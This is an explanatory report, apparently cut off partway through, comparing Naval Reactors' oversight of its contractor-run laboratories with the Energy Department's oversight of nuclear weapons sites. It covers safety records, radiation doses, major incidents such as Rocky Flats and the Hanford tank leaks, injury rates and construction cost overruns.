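# Why Naval Reactors' oversight of contractor laboratories outperformed the Energy Department's oversight of weapons laboratories

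## How the Energy Department runs laboratories through contractors

Naval Reactors is the joint Navy and Energy Department office responsible for the nuclear reactors that power US submarines and aircraft carriers, from design to disposal. It oversees two laboratories, Bettis in Pennsylvania and Knolls in New York, as well as a prototype reactor site in New York and a spent-fuel facility in Idaho. The Energy Department owns both these naval sites and the weapons sites, which are the laboratories, factories and former production plants of the US nuclear weapons program. The weapons sites include Los Alamos in New Mexico, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, and Hanford in Washington State, which produced plutonium. Private companies and universities run both groups of sites under contract.

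Auditors and safety experts have long praised Naval Reactors' oversight of its contractors and have criticized the department's oversight of the weapons sites. If the contrast is real, it is informative because both groups of sites have the same owner, the same legal arrangement and even some of the same companies. It would also matter to a government that hired private laboratories for other hazardous work, such as a public project to build frontier AI. The claim that Naval Reactors "outperformed" needs testing, though, and the answer may differ between safety and cost.

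### How the arrangement works

At a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory, the government owns the land, buildings and equipment, and a management and operating contractor (a company or university) runs it with its own employees rather than civil servants. Federal officials decide what the laboratory works on, pay for the work and check it, partly from Washington and partly through a field office, a government staff stationed at the site.

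Laboratory employees are less closely tied to the contractor than employees of an ordinary company are to their employer. The National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020), a review that Congress ordered, counted more than 55,000 contractor employees in the weapons complex and noted that most keep their jobs when the contract changes hands. The same is true at the naval sites. In 2018 a subsidiary of the engineering company Fluor took them over from a subsidiary of Bechtel, after a transition of about three months that the Naval Sea Systems Command described as a source of stability for the workforce. Replacing a contractor therefore changes the parent company and some senior managers more than it changes the rest of the staff, and the threat of losing the contract falls mainly on the company.

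Most of the financial risk stays with the government. Many of these contracts reimburse the contractor's costs and add a fee. Under such contracts, the government generally bears the risk of an overrun, according to *DOE Contracting* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress. The government also pays for past contamination. Environmental Management, the Energy Department office that cleans up former weapons sites, estimates that its remaining work could last until 2100 and cost $641 billion to $840 billion. *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (2026) put environmental liabilities at the naval sites at about $7 billion. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also commits the department to indemnify its contractors, up to a limit, against public claims after a nuclear incident.

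The department sets rules for its contractors through regulations, which have the force of law, and through internal directives called orders, which bind a contractor once the department writes them into the contract. One order requires contractors to inspect their own work, report and correct problems, and submit a description of their system for doing so to federal officials for approval.

By statute, the director of Naval Reactors sets and enforces the standards for reactor safety and radiation at the naval sites. The department's nuclear safety management regulation expressly excludes the program, as the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General observed in *Nuclear Safety at Naval Reactors' Facilities* (2016). The office that develops the reactors also regulates them. The department also regulates itself at the weapons sites, but an independent federal body, the Defense Nuclear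 Facilities Safety Board, reviews and advises on its work there.

### From the Manhattan Project to NNSA

The arrangement dates from the Second World War, when the Army's Manhattan Project hired the University of California to run Los Alamos and the chemical company DuPont to build and run Hanford. In 1946 Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission to succeed the project, and the commission kept using contractors.

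Naval propulsion joined this system within a few years. Hyman Rickover, then a Navy captain, studied reactor technology at the commission's Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee, and in August 1948 he became head of a new nuclear power branch in the Navy's Bureau of Ships. By 1949, according to the Department of Energy's *The U.S. Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), he had secured an agreement between the commission and the Navy that let him proceed. His organization hired Westinghouse that year to develop Bettis. In 1950 it hired General Electric to find out whether a reactor the company was developing at the commission's Knolls laboratory could power a ship. The first nuclear submarine, USS *Nautilus*, put to sea in 1955. Rickover stayed in charge until 1982.

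In the 1970s the government abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and moved its weapons and naval work to what became the Department of Energy. In 2000 both programs moved to the new National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency that Congress created inside the department. A later congressional panel judged that reform a failure, but both programs remain in NNSA. For Los Alamos and the other active weapons sites, the contrast with Naval Reactors is therefore between two parts of the same agency. Hanford is a partial exception because it is overseen by Environmental Management, a part of the department outside NNSA.

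Naval Reactors kept its place in the Navy through both moves. In February 1982 President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344, reprinted in the U.S. Code (2023), which puts a single director over two units, one in the Energy Department and one in the Navy Department. The director must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, and serves eight years unless the secretaries of energy and the Navy agree to shorten or extend the term. Congress has required the order to stay in force until a later law changes it, and reenacted that protection in December 2025 in the section of the U.S. Code headed *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025). Under this arrangement, the current director, Admiral William Houston, is also a deputy administrator of NNSA.

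### The two systems in 2026

The table divides the weapons sites between the active program, which NNSA runs, and cleanup, which Environmental Management runs. Savannah River in South Carolina has both. The naval budget figure comes from the Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the figures for the active weapons program come from the department's *National Nuclear Security Administration Overview*, and the cleanup figures come from GAO.

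| | Naval sites | Weapons sites: active program | Weapons sites: cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | Bettis, Knolls, the Kesselring prototype site, the Naval Reactors Facility in Idaho | Los Alamos, Livermore, Sandia, Nevada, Pantex, Y-12, Kansas City, Savannah River | 15 sites, including Hanford, part of Los Alamos and some with a history of nuclear energy research |
| Mission | Design and support ship reactors, train operators, examine spent fuel | Design, build and maintain warheads | Treat waste, clean soil and groundwater |
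| Overseeing office | Naval Reactors, within NNSA | NNSA headquarters and field offices | Environmental Management |
| Contractor staff | Nearly 8,000 | About 60,000, most of them at these eight sites | Over 25,000 |
| Budget | $2.13 billion in fiscal 2026, plus Navy money | $20.4 billion in fiscal 2026, plus $3.9 billion from a separate law | About $8 billion a year |
| Contractors | Fluor Marine Propulsion at all four | Triad (Los Alamos), Honeywell (Kansas City) and others | Central Plateau Cleanup Company (Hanford), N3B (Los Alamos) and others |

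Obando (2026) reported in *Fluor subsidiary nabs $2.4B Navy nuclear contract* that the Navy added $2.41 billion to Fluor Marine Propulsion's contract in October 2026 for work in Pittsburgh, Schenectady and Idaho Falls. That is more than the Energy Department's entire 2026 appropriation for Naval Reactors, though it may pay for more than one year's work.

The available counts do not show that Naval Reactors has more federal officials per contractor employee than NNSA. Naval Reactors has 246 approved federal positions in its Energy Department budget, or roughly one for every 33 people at its laboratories. NNSA's main salaries account would pay for 1,992 officials in fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026), or about one for every 30 contractor employees. Both ratios are rough. The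 Naval Reactors ratio leaves out Navy staff who work for the same director, as well as the shipyards and equipment suppliers that his office supervises. The NNSA ratio includes officials who work on nonproliferation. A full count might put Naval Reactors ahead.

Naval Reactors differs more clearly in its lines of command. Its headquarters staff makes all major technical decisions and sets the specifications, while representatives at each site monitor the work. Headquarters accounts for about 72 percent of the salaries and benefits the office has requested for fiscal 2027, and the laboratory field office accounts for the rest. The office typically recruits its federal employees from military engineers who have completed its five-year training program.

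NNSA has a more divided structure. In 2020 the National Academies counted four mission offices (including Naval Reactors), eight support offices for matters such as safety, security and acquisition, and seven field offices. In Environmental Management, another part of the department, field offices have primary responsibility for overseeing contractors, and headquarters mostly oversees the field offices. Los Alamos has two main contractors. Triad runs the laboratory for NNSA, and N3B cleans up old waste for Environmental Management.

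Some of the same companies work in both systems. The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) shows that Fluor, the parent of the naval contractor, is also a partner in the company that runs Savannah River. Defense Daily lists Fluor among Triad's subcontractors at Los Alamos. Bechtel, which ran the naval sites until 2018, formed the company that in 2022 won the contract for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in New Mexico for waste from the weapons program. That contract appears in the Department of Energy's *Major Contracts Summary* (2026). The choice of company is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason for any difference in results between the two systems.

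### What "oversight" covers

Overseeing a nuclear laboratory involves at least four jobs, and an office can do one well and another badly. Safety oversight is meant to prevent harm to employees, neighbors and the environment. Security oversight protects secrets and nuclear material. Federal officials also watch cost and schedule, especially on large construction projects, and judge technical quality, which essentially means whether the reactor or warhead will work.

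The National Academies recorded decades of frustration in Congress over major projects at several weapons sites that ran late and over budget, and over what critics saw as too many safety and security incidents. The laboratories complained of micromanagement, excessive audits and intrusive demands for approval. Federal officials answered that the laboratories cared too little about budgets and were slow to report bad news. Both sides could be right, since an overseer can inspect constantly and still learn of a serious fault late. Tight control cannot be the whole problem, because Naval Reactors says its own headquarters exercises "exacting control" over every part of the program.

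Some of this work is also much easier to measure. When Environmental Management decides how much fee a contractor has earned, it typically has objective measures for cost, schedule and technical performance. It uses subjective criteria where objective ones are not feasible, and GAO gives safety, quality assurance and program management as examples. Technical quality is harder to judge at the weapons laboratories than at Bettis and Knolls. Navy crews use what Bettis and Knolls design every day, in 97 operating reactors at the end of 2024, so a poor design would probably be noticed. The weapons laboratories have to infer whether a warhead would work from experiments, computer models and expert judgment.

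Two GAO judgments show how easily these meanings are confused. Since 1990 GAO has kept the Energy Department's management and oversight of contractors on its High Risk List, a register of government programs that it considers especially vulnerable to waste and mismanagement. GAO (1991) made no recommendations after its review of the naval sites. These judgments do not establish which office is the better overseer, because the 1991 auditors were investigating allegations about radiation, reactor safety, asbestos, waste and the misuse of secrecy. They did not examine construction budgets, and a finding that Bettis handles radiation well is not evidence that Naval Reactors can complete a building on time.

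## Safety and environmental records at naval and weapons sites

GAO's 1991 review is probably the most thorough outside examination of safety at the naval sites. Representative Mike Synar, who chaired a House subcommittee on energy and the environment, requested it in August 1989 because of allegations about the Knolls laboratory. Two former instructors at the naval training site in Windsor, Connecticut, had made similar complaints earlier. GAO (1980) examined their 17 allegations, which included leaks of radioactive water and exposure to asbestos dust.

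### GAO's 1991 review of the naval sites

GAO conducted the review from January 1990 to February 1991. Its staff sent a memorandum to more than 4,000 employees of Knolls and its subcontractors, inviting anyone who knew of a safety, health or environmental problem to contact GAO's Albany office on weekends or after work. They also consulted two outside groups, the Government Accountability Project and the Natural Resources Defense Council, and followed up specific allegations. A nuclear engineer on the staff studied the reactor designs. GAO's health and safety manager inspected every site except Windsor for asbestos and took 57 air samples.

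When one employee reported that an area at Knolls was radioactive enough to need warning signs, the auditors measured it themselves. They found some contamination, but far below the level that requires a sign, and learned that Knolls had already cleaned up higher levels there. At Bettis they found a radioactive spot smaller than a dime on the floor of a building the laboratory had already decontaminated. The spot was within federal standards but exceeded Bettis's own limit, which allowed nothing above background, and Bettis removed it.

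GAO searched exposure records and incident reports going back to 1967 and found no evidence that anyone had exceeded the federal radiation limit of 5 rem a year. (The rem is a unit of radiation dose, and the average American receives about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources.) Nobody had exceeded the program's own limit of 2 rem a year since 1984. GAO concluded that doses were lower overall than at commercial nuclear facilities and the Energy Department's other facilities.

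To test the records, GAO auditors checked the entries for 153 workers and reviewed 16 incidents at Bettis in which people might have inhaled or swallowed radioactive material. Nobody had, although Naval Reactors raised the recorded external dose in five cases after reconstructing what had happened. The auditors chose the 153 workers by judgment, not at random, so the check could have missed isolated errors, but it would probably have exposed systematic falsification.

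The nine prototype reactors had also run for a combined 247 reactor-years without an accident that damaged fuel. This was partly because the reactors were small and crews seldom ran them at full power during training. The seven still operating had less combined power than one typical commercial reactor. GAO's engineer concluded that the designs would meet the intent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety criteria once upgrades then under way were finished. One reactor in Idaho did not directly meet the commission's siting rule, because a severe hypothetical accident would have exceeded dose limits at the site boundary. The commission still accepted it because almost nobody lived nearby and the emergency plans were sufficient.

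GAO found one serious lapse in about 20 years of asbestos work. Over three months in 1986, Navy personnel removed asbestos at the Kesselring site under the direction of Knolls, and airborne levels exceeded federal limits. A five-member board from Naval Reactors blamed fundamental weaknesses in how Knolls planned, performed and controlled the work. Knolls then rebuilt its asbestos program along the lines of its radiation controls. None of GAO's 57 air samples contained a significant amount of asbestos, though the inspectors saw torn wrapping on pipes. By then, according to GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1991), Naval Reactors had approved a ten-year, $68 million program to remove or stabilize asbestos at all its facilities. The 1986 episode is an exception to the program's reputation, because Knolls controlled radiation closely but managed a familiar industrial hazard badly, with a government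 field office on site.

The older environmental record was also mixed. Until 1978 Knolls and Kesselring buried acids, solvents, paint and other chemical waste in landfills. Wells around Knolls later showed elevated lead, chromium and vinyl chloride. At Bettis, groundwater contained more of the solvent tetrachloroethylene than drinking-water standards allow, and in July 1990 Pennsylvania issued a notice of violation over pollution from past disposal. The Idaho site listed 68 potentially hazardous areas, 30 of which it suspected of containing chemical or radioactive waste. GAO found no immediate health hazard, partly because nobody drank the groundwater near Knolls or Bettis. The worst radioactive contamination at Knolls came from plutonium separation research for the Atomic Energy Commission in the early 1950s, which was not naval work.

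GAO's staff had full access and read thousands of classified documents. They questioned the classification of 11, and the program's classifiers agreed that six contained nothing classified. One of the improperly classified reports described a crane that had rolled 10 feet in high winds, and another described a mild electric shock from a vending machine. GAO attributed the improper classification to excessive caution and saw no sign of a cover-up, because documents about asbestos problems, chemical spills and radioactive contamination had been left unclassified. It also thought secrecy had contributed to public mistrust of the program.

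Secrecy still limits any comparison between the naval and weapons sites. Much of the information about naval reactors is unavailable to outside researchers, and Naval Reactors prepares and publishes its own annual safety reports. GAO's check of the underlying records is now 35 years old.

### Radiation doses since 1958

*Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026) lists doses for every year from 1958 to 2025, including years before and after those GAO covered. Its tables show that nobody at these sites received more than 2 rem in a year after 1978, a longer period without such a dose than GAO described.

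Naval Reactors achieved its good record over time. The tables contain 140 cases between 1958 and 1966 in which someone received more than 5 rem in a year, 58 of them at the prototype sites in 1965 alone. Those doses did not necessarily break the rules at the time, because the federal limits in force from 1960 applied to each quarter and to a lifetime, but not to each year. Fourteen people did exceed the quarterly limit of 3 rem after 1960, including one who received 8.1 rem, but nobody exceeded it after 1973. GAO's starting date of 1967 is the year Naval Reactors adopted its own annual limit of 5 rem. The Atomic Energy Commission did not set the same limit until 1974.

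In 2025 the naval sites monitored 5,604 people, whose doses added up to 25.4 rem. The average was about 0.005 rem, or less than a fiftieth of what an American typically receives from natural sources. The total rose slightly from 2024 because of work to retire a prototype at Kesselring.

Doses across the rest of the department are also low. In *U.S. Department of Energy Occupational Radiation Exposure Report for CY 2024*, Hagemeyer and Holcomb (2026) reported a combined dose of 926.8 rem among 84,969 monitored people, an average of about 0.011 rem per person. The average at the naval sites that year was 0.004 rem. It makes little difference whether the department's total includes the naval sites, since they would account for less than 3 percent of it.

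Nobody in the department's records received more than 5 rem in any year from 2020 to 2024. One person, a Los Alamos employee, received more than 2 rem, the department's administrative control level. The employee received 3.0 rem in 2020 after a glove on a glovebox (a sealed cabinet for handling dangerous material) failed and radioactive material escaped into the air.

Naval sites have a lower average radiation dose, but the gap is hard to attribute to oversight alone. Five sites accounted for 86 percent of the Energy Department's combined dose, and Los Alamos had the largest share. Employees at Los Alamos handle plutonium in gloveboxes, while naval reactors keep their fuel sealed behind heavy shielding. The naval average also includes Navy trainees, who spend only about six months at an operating reactor.

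Changes in workload also explain part of the decline in radiation doses at both sets of sites. The combined dose at department facilities has fallen by 89 percent since 1986, as weapons production gave way to cleanup. At the naval sites it fell by about 96 percent between 1986 and 2024, but the number of operating prototypes also fell, from seven at the time of GAO's review to one.

### Rocky Flats, Hanford and Savannah River

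GAO's 1980s reports on the weapons sites were much harsher than its report on the naval sites. GAO (1981) found that the department's program was not adequate to assure safe and healthful working conditions at its nuclear facilities, and wanted the department to handle employees' complaints and safety violations better. GAO's *Nuclear Energy* (1986) reviewed nine weapons facilities and found that groundwater at eight of them contained radioactive or hazardous substances at levels above proposed standards. Six had contaminated soil in unexpected places, some of it off site, although the department saw a potential threat to public health at only one.

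The groundwater at Knolls and Bettis was polluted too, so contamination alone does not distinguish the two systems. The weapons sites differed more in how much dangerous material they held and in how long officials tolerated known problems or failed to notice new ones. The weapons complex's active and cleanup programs together now have more than ten times as many contractor employees as the naval sites, so more accidents would be expected there even if oversight were equally good.

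Rocky Flats, a factory near Denver that made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, is the best-known failure. It had serious fires in 1957 and 1969. On June 6, 1989, agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant to look for evidence of environmental crimes. The contractor, Rockwell International, pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten violations of hazardous waste and clean water laws and paid a fine of $18.5 million. Its violations included illegally storing hazardous waste, some of it in blocks of pond sludge mixed with cement that failed to harden properly.

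Department officials knew of violations at the plant and let production continue. The FBI affidavit that supported the raid cited a 1986 internal department memorandum acknowledging illegal waste facilities there. Officials were slower to deal with the plutonium collecting in the buildings' exhaust ducts. Plutonium work had stopped by 1990, and the plant never resumed production. That year, the department estimated that the ducts held about 62 pounds, enough to start an accidental chain reaction if arranged the wrong way.

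Some of the worst releases at Hanford were a known result of the work. From late 1944, Hanford's plants dissolved reactor fuel to extract plutonium, which released large amounts of radioactive iodine into the air, mostly in the first few years. In December 1949, the operators deliberately released several thousand curies of it in a military experiment called the Green Run. People living downwind learned of the releases only in 1986, when the Energy Department published thousands of pages of historical documents. The Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for both producing plutonium and protecting the public, had kept the releases secret.

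The leaks from Hanford's waste tanks involved a more ordinary failure of supervision. In 1973 underground tank T-106 lost about 115,000 gallons of highly radioactive liquid over roughly seven weeks. Employees recorded the falling level, but nobody responsible for the tank reviewed the readings and acted on them. T-106 was one of 149 older tanks with a single steel shell. The department eventually listed 67 of these as known or suspected leakers, with total losses of about a million gallons. In 2021 it announced that another of the old tanks, B-109, was leaking waste into the soil.

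Savannah River is the closest comparison to the naval sites, because the dispute there was about reactors. Fultz recounts it in *Environmental, Safety, and Health Oversight of the Department of Energy's Operations*, GAO's 1988 testimony to a House subcommittee. The site's reactors, which made material for weapons, might have been unable to cool their cores in a severe accident. The contractor cut their power in the fall of 1986. After GAO raised the issue at a Senate hearing in March 1987, the department cut power again, because the National Academy of Sciences considered the first reduction too small. It made a third cut at one reactor in February 1988. At about the same time, the department shut down Hanford's last production reactor after more than a year of debate about its safety.

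In August 1988, operators at Savannah River tried to restart the P Reactor after a long shutdown, and it did not respond as their calculations had predicted. They continued with the restart before they understood why. By the end of that month, none of the site's reactors was running. That fall, Congress published a 1985 memorandum in which an employee of the contractor, DuPont, listed 30 significant reactor incidents over almost three decades. Department officials in Washington, who had relied mainly on their own field office at the site for such information, said they had not known about many of the incidents.

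Restarting the reactors was very hard. Westinghouse replaced DuPont in 1989 and spent years on repairs and retraining. In December 1991, shortly before the planned restart of K Reactor, a leak released water containing tritium (radioactive hydrogen) into streams that feed the Savannah River. The reactor ran briefly in 1992, and the department then gave up on restarting it. Westinghouse had run Bettis for Naval Reactors since 1949, but its experience in the naval program did not enable it to repair a weapons site quickly.

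### Los Alamos in 2004, 2013 and 2014

By the 2000s the weapons sites had more rules and more outside scrutiny than in the 1980s, including advice from the Safety Board. Los Alamos still had three major interruptions in ten years.

In July 2004 the director of Los Alamos, Pete Nanos, stopped almost all work there because two computer disks containing classified data seemed to be missing and a laser had injured a student's eye a few days earlier. Investigators eventually concluded that employees had created bar codes for disks that never existed. The laboratory resumed work in stages over several months, and estimates of the shutdown's cost ranged from about $120 million to $370 million. The shutdown showed that neither the laboratory nor the government had an inventory good enough to tell a stolen disk from a clerical error.

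The stoppage in 2013 had more to do with nuclear safety. In June the laboratory paused most work in its plutonium facility, PF-4, because of weaknesses in its controls against criticality, an accidental nuclear chain reaction. Such an accident can kill people nearby within days or weeks. The controls depend largely on limiting how much plutonium sits in one place. In 2011 employees had placed eight plutonium rods close together to photograph them. The laboratory was also short of criticality specialists, which federal officials had known for years. Some operations did not resume until 2016 or later.

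On February 14, 2014, a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, the underground repository in New Mexico. The laboratory's waste crews had mixed nitrate salts with an organic cat litter to absorb liquid. Nitrates can react with organic material, and the mixture heated until the drum failed. The release exposed about 20 employees to small amounts of radioactive material and closed the repository for almost three years. The department's investigators judged the accident preventable. The contractors had not properly reviewed the change from a mineral absorbent to an organic one, and federal officials at the field offices had not caught the mistake.

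Too little supervision does not explain all of these cases. The main problem in 2013 was that officials did not act on what they knew, while in 2014 they missed a technical change that any competent chemist could have questioned. The Safety Board had already complained that the department repeated its mistakes. In *Safety Management of Complex, High-Hazard Organizations*, a technical report for the board, Matthews, McConnell and DiNunno (2004) described a release of plutonium in 1994 from storage cans that caught fire. The department investigated, drew up requirements for safer containers and circulated the lessons, but the site had another release of the same material in 2003.

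By contrast, Matthews and his coauthors credited Naval Reactors with an "excellent safety record," which they attributed to technical competence, discipline and a culture in which people quickly report problems up and down the chain of command. Their explanation is the informed opinion of specialists who also knew the weapons sites well, but they did not test it by measuring how quickly each system found comparable faults.

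### Findings from 2025 and 2026

The most recent findings are more about aging facilities and precursors to accidents than about accidents. GAO reported in 2026 that Environmental Management's roughly 4,300 operating facilities at the cleanup sites needed more than $1.5 billion in repairs as of June 2025. Its 2026 maintenance request was 80 percent higher than its 2020 maintenance spending. Savannah River and Hanford accounted for nearly two-thirds of the repair needs (Acharya, 2026, *GAO: DOE's nuclear waste facilities need $1.5 billion in repairs*). GAO warned that the backlog increased safety risks, but more than 80 percent of the facilities were in good or very good condition, and only about 7 percent were in poor or very poor condition.

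The naval sites also have old buildings to clean up, though at a small fraction of the cost. The most dangerous, according to GAO's *Environmental Liabilities* (2026), is a laboratory building at Bettis, where contamination in the soil could spread and threaten nearby water. Naval Reactors collects and treats rainwater there, which a 2024 environmental report found effective in protecting the groundwater.

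Naval Reactors has turned to Environmental Management, the office that cleans up the weapons sites, for the demolition work. Naval officials told GAO that their strict radiation controls made sense in working buildings but were inefficient in buildings awaiting demolition. Environmental Management instead adjusts its controls to the hazard in each part of a building.

Serious near misses at the naval sites rose to 51 in 2025, from between 36 and 39 in each of the previous four years (Mueller, Gang and Petit 2026, *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report*). The program counts events that could have caused a serious injury but caused none that needed more than first aid. Examples include a fall of more than six feet and work on live electrical equipment without proper controls. The increase came largely from problems with fall protection, mostly among subcontractors on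 construction projects, and from a mixed category of unsafe behavior and conditions.

The same paper described an overall downward trend over nearly 20 years, which may be true, but 2025 was the worst of the five years it charted. Reported near misses can rise because a workplace has become more dangerous or because employees have become more willing to report them. The first explanation is at least plausible here, because the paper attributed many of the incidents to a failure to recognize hazards.

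### Injury rates and rare accidents

The two systems publish directly comparable statistics only on ordinary injuries, and on these the naval sites have no clear advantage. The table gives the number of cases per 200,000 hours of work, roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. All the figures come from Mueller, Gang and Petit, who took the department's figures from its own database and the industry figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

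| | Naval Reactors | Energy Department | US general industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recordable injuries and illnesses, 2024 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 2.6 |
| All recordable injuries and illnesses, 2025 | 0.73 | 0.72 | Not yet published |
| Cases with days away from work, 2024 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.9 |
| Cases with days away from work, 2025 | 0.29 | 0.16 | Not yet published |

In 2024, both systems' rates of recordable cases were less than a third of the general industrial rate. Naval Reactors' average rate over the five years to 2025 was slightly lower than the department's, but its rate of injuries that kept people away from work was higher. Its staff attributed many of the recent cases to fitness tests and training for security guards. A rate of 0.73 at the naval sites means about 65 cases a year, so a few more cases could change which system has the lower rate.

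More importantly, injury statistics are a poor measure of nuclear safety. A recordable injury is one that needs more than first aid, such as a broken arm or a cut that requires stitches. The causes of falls and lifting strains have little to do with the causes of a plutonium fire or a chain reaction. A site can reduce common injuries through better training and equipment even as its criticality specialists leave or nobody checks its tank readings. Catastrophes are also so rare that the annual injury rate barely reflects the danger of one before it happens.

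At Safety Board hearings in 2003, several senior Energy Department officials cited falling injury rates as evidence that the department's safety management was working, and one noted that the rates had reached a historic low. Matthews and colleagues called this false logic. They argued that low injury rates could even make a severe accident more likely if managers responded by relaxing controls and oversight.

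Their example came from the commercial nuclear industry. Regulators had considered the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio the best performer in its region. In 2002 inspectors discovered that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner layer of stainless steel to hold in the pressure. The performance indicators had shown no problem. There had been physical clues, such as rust particles clogging the air coolers, but no one had traced them to the cause.

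Death counts are not a much better guide. Naval Reactors sites have had two work-related deaths since 1970, both subcontractor employees who fell, and none since 1986. Across the department's defense nuclear work, Matthews and colleagues attributed only four accidental deaths to radiation between 1943 and August 2004. Transport, construction and other industrial accidents caused the vast majority of the rest. Counts of accidental deaths also leave out cancers that appear years after exposure, which matter more at places like Hanford and Rocky Flats.

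The naval sites had no severe reactor accidents, which is encouraging but does not establish how safe the reactors were. An unacceptably dangerous reactor might have an accident that damaged its fuel once every 82 years of operation, on average. If such accidents happened at random, nine of these reactors would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting through the 247 reactor-years in GAO's review without one. The record rules out very poor safety with reasonable confidence, but it is too short to show whether the reactor program was good or exceptional. The Navy's reactors at sea have operated for far more years, which would support a stronger conclusion, but they are on ships with Navy crews, so their record is weaker evidence about how well the office supervises contractors on land.

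## Construction costs and delays under both overseers

Naval Reactors has a better record on reactor safety than on construction. Naval Reactors, NNSA's weapons program and Environmental Management all hire contractors to build or demolish large nuclear facilities, and GAO has examined the costs of all three. The main naval project has exceeded its original budget by a larger percentage than any of the 16 weapons projects in GAO's latest assessment.

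### Why GAO lists the contracts as high-risk

GAO put the department's contracts on its High Risk List in 1990 mainly because the department reimbursed nearly all of its contractors' costs without adequately overseeing their work, according to GAO's *Energy Management*. The department had inherited this approach from the Atomic Energy Commission, which gave contractors wide leeway under what GAO's *Department of Energy* called a philosophy of "least interference."

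The department also lacked the means to check its contractors' bills. In the early 1990s, GAO found that the department's field finance offices had too few staff to review contractors' financial practices and that audits of contractors' costs ran late. According to GAO's *Energy Management* (1993), the department had spent $1.6 billion on information for its managers and staff but still lacked the financial information it needed to manage its contracts.

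GAO has since narrowed the listing twice, according to its *Department of Energy's Contract and Project Management*. In January 2009 it removed the department's Office of Science, which had made progress, but kept NNSA and Environmental Management. In February 2013 it removed those two offices' smaller projects but kept their contracts and their projects of $750 million or more.

An agency must meet five criteria to leave GAO's High-Risk List: leadership commitment, capacity, an action plan, monitoring and demonstrated progress. In February 2025 GAO judged that NNSA had fully met only the first. Naval Reactors is part of NNSA, and GAO's explanation of the listing neither mentions nor exempts it. The listing is therefore not evidence that GAO thinks Naval Reactors controls costs better than the rest of the agency.

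### NNSA's major projects

GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) covers 28 NNSA projects that cost at least $100 million each and more than $30 billion together. Sixteen had a baseline, which is the cost, completion date and scope that senior officials approve before full construction begins. GAO compared each baseline with the department's estimates as of June 2025.

The 16 projects were $4.8 billion over their combined original baselines of $14.2 billion. In 2023, a slightly different group of projects was $2.1 billion over. Total delays had grown from 9 years to 30, though these totals add up delays on projects running at the same time.

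Two buildings of the Uranium Processing Facility at Y-12, in Tennessee, account for almost 80 percent of the overrun. The facility will process uranium for nuclear weapons and naval reactor fuel and take over work from a 1945 building. In December 2024 the department approved a new estimate of $10.35 billion for the whole facility, nearly $4 billion more than the previous estimate. GAO (2025) put the delay to full operations at eight years. Construction of the two buildings is about six years late, and GAO's total of 30 years includes that delay twice, once for each building.

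NNSA blamed the contractor for most of this. It said the contractor had forecast costs and schedules badly and revised its plans so often that they hid how the work was going. Important subcontracts had no incentives or penalties, and services, materials and equipment arrived late. On other projects, NNSA officials cited weak management by the main contractors, poor work by suppliers and subcontractors, and higher prices. These explanations are plausible, but they come from the agency whose job was to check the contractors' forecasts.

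Only six of the 16 projects were still on their original cost and schedule, but NNSA was already revising the baselines of three of them, and the other three had started reporting too recently for GAO to judge. NNSA's goal is to finish 90 percent of its projects within 10 percent of their cost baselines.

The total also leaves out cost growth on projects that do not yet have a baseline. NNSA's preliminary estimate for the main plutonium building at Savannah River was $6.9 billion to $11.1 billion, but in its 2026 budget request NNSA said the building could cost over $22 billion. A lithium facility at Y-12, which NNSA once expected to cost at most $1.5 billion, could cost more than $6 billion, and NNSA plans to reduce the facility's scope.

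GAO also left out Naval Reactors' two major projects. The Energy Department's project management order does not directly bind Naval Reactors, and the two projects do not report detailed data to the department's project database. GAO therefore considered them difficult to assess reliably and gave only their estimated costs and completion dates, in an appendix. The estimate for one of them, a spent fuel facility in Idaho, had risen from $1.69 billion to $4.53 billion. Including that facility would have increased the total overrun from $4.8 billion to about $7.7 billion.

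### Hanford's Waste Treatment Plant

Environmental Management has had at least as much trouble with the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant at Hanford, which is meant to turn radioactive waste from the site's underground tanks into glass. When the department hired Bechtel to build the plant in December 2000, it expected to pay about $4.3 billion and to finish in 2011. By 2006 the estimate was $12.3 billion. In its 2019 High Risk List update, GAO expected the plant to cost well over the department's latest estimate of $17 billion and said quality problems and other difficulties had delayed it by decades.

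Some of these problems lasted years after officials learned of them. In April 2018, six years after major safety and quality faults were discovered, GAO found that the contractor had not finished its planned corrections and that some faults were recurring. That December, the department raised its estimate for the entire Hanford cleanup by $82 billion, to $242 billion, partly because of the plant. The plant began making glass from the less radioactive part of the waste in October 2025, but the facilities for the most radioactive part are unfinished.

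Environmental Management's other cost estimates have also risen. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) reports that the combined estimate for the office's most expensive construction and demolition projects was more than $2 billion higher than in 2022, and that the estimate for its largest continuing activities, such as treating soil, was about $75 billion higher. The department could not fully explain the increases, and said that some estimates were inaccurate or included increases it had already counted.

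Better data may help control costs and delays. In a separate review of five Environmental Management projects, GAO found that only one was ahead of schedule and under budget. That project's contractors had kept consistent, reliable data that federal officials could use to find problems quickly. Five projects are too few to establish that the data caused the better performance.

### The naval spent fuel facility

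Naval Reactors sends used fuel from submarines and aircraft carriers by rail to its site in Idaho. Employees there unload submarine fuel into a water pool, examine it and package it for dry storage. Parts of the site date from the 1950s, and the existing building cannot unload the long containers that now carry fuel from aircraft carriers. Naval Reactors is storing the carrier fuel unprocessed until a replacement building opens. In 2024 its officials expected the backlog to last until the early 2040s.

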